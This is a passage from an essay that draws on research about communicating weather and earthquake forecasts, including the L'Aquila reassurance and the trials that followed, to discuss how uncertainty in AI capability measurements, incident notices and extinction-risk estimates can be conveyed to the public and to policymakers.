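The containment effect appeared among students looking at invented storms on a screen, so it doesn't depend on a weather service's track record. The usual explanation, that people sort things into categories, isn't specific to storms either. The effect should therefore also appear with METR's error bars. Someone who takes the top of the bar as the most a model can do will underestimate the danger, and someone who takes the bottom as a guaranteed minimum will trust the model with too much.

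A range written in a sentence can have the same effect. Before the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, forecasters gave the city two figures, an expected flood stage and a lower one. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) reports that people interpreted this range in different ways and generally didn't realise that the river could rise much higher.

The hurricane experiments on single lines carry over to AI less directly. Students in those experiments often chose the wrong oil rig because a line ran through it. METR's fitted trend line, by contrast, deserves the attention it gets. People are more likely to rely too much on the newest dot, the headline figure and any extension of the line into the future. METR's three doubling times implied very different horizons for November 2026, and a chart that extended only one of them would have hidden the difference.

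**Words and numbers.** Expressing uncertainty in both words and numbers has the best evidence of all, including a study in 24 countries and an experiment in which it raised correct readings of intelligence reports from 59% to 82%. Readers of AI safety reports have much the same task as those participants, so the finding should carry over almost unchanged.

Policymakers need numerical probabilities too. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Fischhoff recounts that Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

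Officials may also carry a phrase's meaning from one field to another. A 2007 US intelligence estimate explained that analysts use "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event that is serious enough to mention. Anthropic used almost the same words in 2025 about a model it considered close to its danger threshold. A senator who has read intelligence reports for years could easily think Anthropic meant a remote possibility.

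The dual format can't help when nobody has a defensible probability to give, and it can do harm because readers tend to believe a narrow range even when no evidence supports it.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. The experiments varied the topic, the size of the uncertainty and whether it appeared in words or numbers. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* adds that the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving its numerical range.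 In a later experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) reported that a range may slightly lower trust in the number.

These experiments dealt with uncertainty about present facts, such as immigration figures, rather than about the future. They therefore apply better to METR's measurements than to forecasts, because a model's time horizon is also a present fact that nobody knows exactly. They apply less well to system cards, because readers who see a range from a statistics office as honest may see one as evasive when it comes from a company selling the product. No experiment has compared the two sources for AI.

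The research on tornado false alarms is the least useful for extinction warnings. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes is slightly inconvenienced and sees the warning fail, perhaps several times in a few years. Most people have nothing in particular to do in response to an extinction warning, and Hubinger's can't fail before 2036. Studies of Alabama households are therefore no evidence of whether the public will stop listening to extinction warnings.

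The findings on false alarms are more relevant to people who receive repeated AI alerts and have to act on them, such as security staff who install an urgent update after each incident notice. They soon learn whether the update was necessary, and each response takes an evening's work. Even for them, the weather evidence suggests that false alarms have at most a modest effect on whether people respond. Officials may also mind false alarms less than forecasters fear. According to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, decision-makers in both severe weather and disease outbreaks often prefer more false alarms to more missed events.

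People who hear an alarm without a number may also guess one that the speaker never meant. In the 2005 survey on bird flu, technology experts gave higher figures than the public health experts, most of whom said around 10%. Fischhoff thinks the technology experts had probably noticed how concerned the others were and assumed the probability was high. Press coverage was enormous but left out the probability. A reader who assumed the public health experts meant 70% would later consider them alarmist, even though a year without a pandemic is the likely outcome when the probability is 10%. This is a reason to think Hubinger was right to give a number, even without showing the calculation.

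People who saw the new hurricane map were better at finding areas under a watch but no more inclined to protect themselves. The gap between understanding and action is probably wider for AI capability claims, because even someone who fully understands METR's chart has no protective step comparable to sheltering from a storm. A legislator can hold a hearing or require inspections, so a clearer chart is more likely to change what happens. This is a guess based on legislators' circumstances, since the weather studies tested residents and students.

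Forecasters increasingly describe the weather's likely effects as well as the weather itself. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues give the example of a wind that may destroy thatched homes but leave brick ones standing, so that neighbours need different warnings. Saying that an AI has "a time horizon of 27 hours" is like giving a storm's wind speed without its effects. A security manager would learn much more about what to protect from the statement "AI agents can now find unknown flaws in a company's servers and combine them to break in."

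Even for tornadoes, there is little evidence that warning tiers change behaviour. Tiers also need an agreed action for each level. Companies already use thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1, but these determine only which safeguards the company itself applies. A severity scale for incidents is more promising, because regulators could attach a duty to each level.

### Publics and policymakers

In communicating with the public, lessons from weather forecasting are most useful for AI incident notices. A notice about stolen credentials, like a tornado warning, gives readers something to do and a reason to do it soon. The National Research Council saw a dilemma in such urgent warnings. Adding uncertainty can confuse the message and delay action, but people who have seen earlier warnings fail will guess for themselves how reliable this one is. The Council suggested including at least some consistent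 information about confidence. An AI incident notice could do this by putting "replace your access tokens today" first and the unanswered questions after it.

For policymakers, the experience of weather forecasting is most useful for judging claims about AI capabilities. They can ask what assumptions a claim rests on, compare METR's range with other measures, and decide whether to pay for better tests. Legislators need more detail in an incident notice than customers do, especially about which safeguards failed, but they can usually wait a few weeks for a reliable account.

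The weather findings are least useful for communicating extinction risk to the public. A better chart or a printed range can prevent some misreadings, but it can't supply a record of past cases or a useful action people can take at home.

### A test: the reassurance at L'Aquila

Most of these findings come from hazards on which forecasters get plenty of feedback. They get very little on large earthquakes, so an earthquake that followed an official reassurance is a fair test of whether the judgements still hold when feedback is scarce.

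In January 2009, small tremors became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements. At least two predictions were false alarms that led some people to leave their towns. The government's Major Risk Commission, a panel of experts, met in L'Aquila on March 31. Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection, described the meeting beforehand as "more of a media operation" to reassure people, in a call recorded by investigators.

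The experts concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors a sure sign of a strong earthquake. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, calls this correct but suggests that it was incomplete. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, went much further, wrongly saying that according to scientists there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. Jordan, who later chaired an international inquiry, says he made the remark at a press conference before the meeting. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* describes a television interview with De Bernardinis, recorded a few hours before the meeting and broadcast after it, which viewers could easily have taken for the experts' conclusion.

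Late on April 5 a strong tremor shook the city. People there customarily spend the night outdoors after such a shock, but Vincenzo Vittorini remembered the official statements and persuaded his family to stay in their flat. A few hours later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people, including his wife and daughter.

Jordan estimates that the tremors had made a large earthquake perhaps 100 times more likely than usual. Even so, an alarm would have been false more than 99% of the time. Residents needed to know both facts, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, a large earthquake would give the occupant of a fragile building a 1-in-20 chance of dying, and a life is valued at $5 million. On a normal night, when the chance of such an earthquake is 1 in 100,000, staying indoors has an expected cost of $2.50. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost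 is $250, which makes a night in the car worthwhile even though there will almost certainly be no large earthquake. In a sturdy building, where the occupant's chance of dying in the earthquake is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost at this higher risk is only 50 cents, so staying in bed is the better choice.

Officials instead tried to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake would come. Jordan says many people understood their answer as an "anti-alarm", a statement that there would be no large earthquake. That amounts to a forecast of 0%, which a single large earthquake would refute.

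The case supports the conclusion about words and numbers. "A large earthquake in the next few days is very unlikely (less than 1%), but perhaps 100 times more likely than usual" would have been accurate and much harder to mistake for "no danger". The case fits less well with the finding that information often fails to change what people do. According to the prosecution, 29 people died because they stayed indoors when they would otherwise have gone out. Going out was already an easy and familiar precaution, and the reassurance only had to stop them from taking it.

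A reassurance about AI can also lead a government to drop a precaution it was about to take. The International AI Safety Report's statement that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control should therefore be worded at least as carefully as its warnings. The statement comes with a caveat, but readers may hear only the reassurance, just as De Bernardinis's remark reached more people than the experts' more careful wording.

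### The trials and what seismologists changed

Italy prosecuted seven men for giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information", though many scientists believed the charge was failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In October 2012 a court found all seven guilty of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison (Mackinnon, 2014, *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*). Physics World reports that the trial judge criticised their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation.

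Appeal judges cleared the six experts in November 2014. The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter* explains that the judges found that only De Bernardinis's words could be proven to have influenced some victims' actions. They cut his sentence to two years, acquitting him over 16 deaths but not the other 13. A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the experts' acquittals, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that it also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

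The courts could separate the advice from the public reassurance because different people had given them. Jordan's main lesson is to keep those roles apart, with scientists estimating the hazard and officials weighing the downsides of acting. An AI company estimates the risk of its own model, decides whether to release it and explains the decision to the public, so if something went wrong, it would be hard to tell which of these it had done badly.

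Jordan's inquiry reported six months after the earthquake. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) recommended that officials publish probabilities continuously, even when nothing is happening, so that people would know what a normal figure looked like before a crisis. It also called for an independent panel to interpret the forecasts and for probability thresholds, set in advance, that would trigger particular actions.

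Italian seismologists built the system, which forecasts earthquakes for the coming week in each of 8,993 squares on a map. It issues new forecasts every midnight and after every tremor of magnitude 3.5 or more. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023) compared 3,407 of these forecasts, from 2013 to 2020, with the earthquakes that followed. The number of earthquakes fell outside the model's 99% interval 63 times, compared with about 34 expected from a perfectly calibrated model. The main failures came during the destructive series that began near Amatrice in August 2016, when people most needed good forecasts. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to small aftershocks that the instruments miss just after a large shock.

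As of 2023 the forecasts went only to the Major Risk Commission, not to the public, and Spassiani and colleagues named unclear legal responsibility as a major obstacle to publishing them. The trials had punished a false reassurance, but they also left scientists wary of saying anything. A law that punished AI companies for every mistaken risk estimate might similarly lead them to say only "we can't rule it out", which can't be proved wrong.

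New Zealand and the United States publish forecasts during particular earthquake sequences. According to Eos' *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2024), few other countries have such systems, and researchers still need to test how best to communicate the risk of an improbable but very destructive event. The weather findings haven't settled how to do this for earthquakes, so they are unlikely to have settled it for AI.

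### Probabilities with and without a record

A meteorologist could object to comparing AI forecasts with weather forecasts. People can rely on weather forecasters' rain probabilities because they have been shown to be well calibrated. Fischhoff contrasts these forecasters with the foreign policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years and found to be generally overconfident. AI forecasters also make judgements about companies, governments and inventions, so they may well resemble Tetlock's experts. Printing "70%" in a safety report would then make the estimate seem as reliable as a weather forecast, without a similar record of calibration to support it.

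This objection is right about most AI probabilities today, because the available record is too small to show whether anyone is calibrated. In the two available cases, Cotra's January forecast of METR's longest time horizon looks good so far, while the AI Futures Project's model gave a very low chance to something that then happened.

Forecasters could start to build a record by publishing dated probabilities and scoring them. Suppose a company gives a 90% chance to each of 30 statements about its own tests, and only 21 turn out to be true. A calibrated forecaster would get 21 or fewer right about one time in 500, so readers could conclude that the company was overconfident. Thirty forecasts wouldn't reveal a small error, such as giving a 70% chance to events that happen 65% of the time, but large errors matter most to a policymaker.

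A company could improve its score by choosing easy questions. Seismologists have dealt with a similar temptation. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting wanted outsiders to test each method blind, under rules fixed before the results came in, and to reject any method that did no better than long-term earthquake rates. For AI, an independent body could set the questions, and forecasters would have to do better than a simple extension of METR's trend line.

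Scoring may also change how experts behave. Fischhoff warns that experts may expect to gain more from bravado or vagueness than from candour unless their organisation rewards accuracy. Participants in the National Research Council workshop recommended reporting on forecast quality after every important event, which would reveal bad misses as well as successes.

A good forecasting record on ordinary events is still weak evidence of skill on the rarest ones. Seismologists can partly overcome this problem because earthquake frequency follows a regular pattern. The commission's full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), explains that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so an active fault system has roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. A model's success on the many small earthquakes is therefore some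 evidence of how well it will do on the few large ones.

Nobody has found such a pattern for AI. A hundred incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might precede one catastrophe, or a million might, or the catastrophe might come from something unrelated to them. Within a few years, AI forecasters could earn trust for their forecasts of time horizons, test results and the next stages of an investigation. But a probability of extinction would still be a personal judgement, even from the forecaster with the best score.
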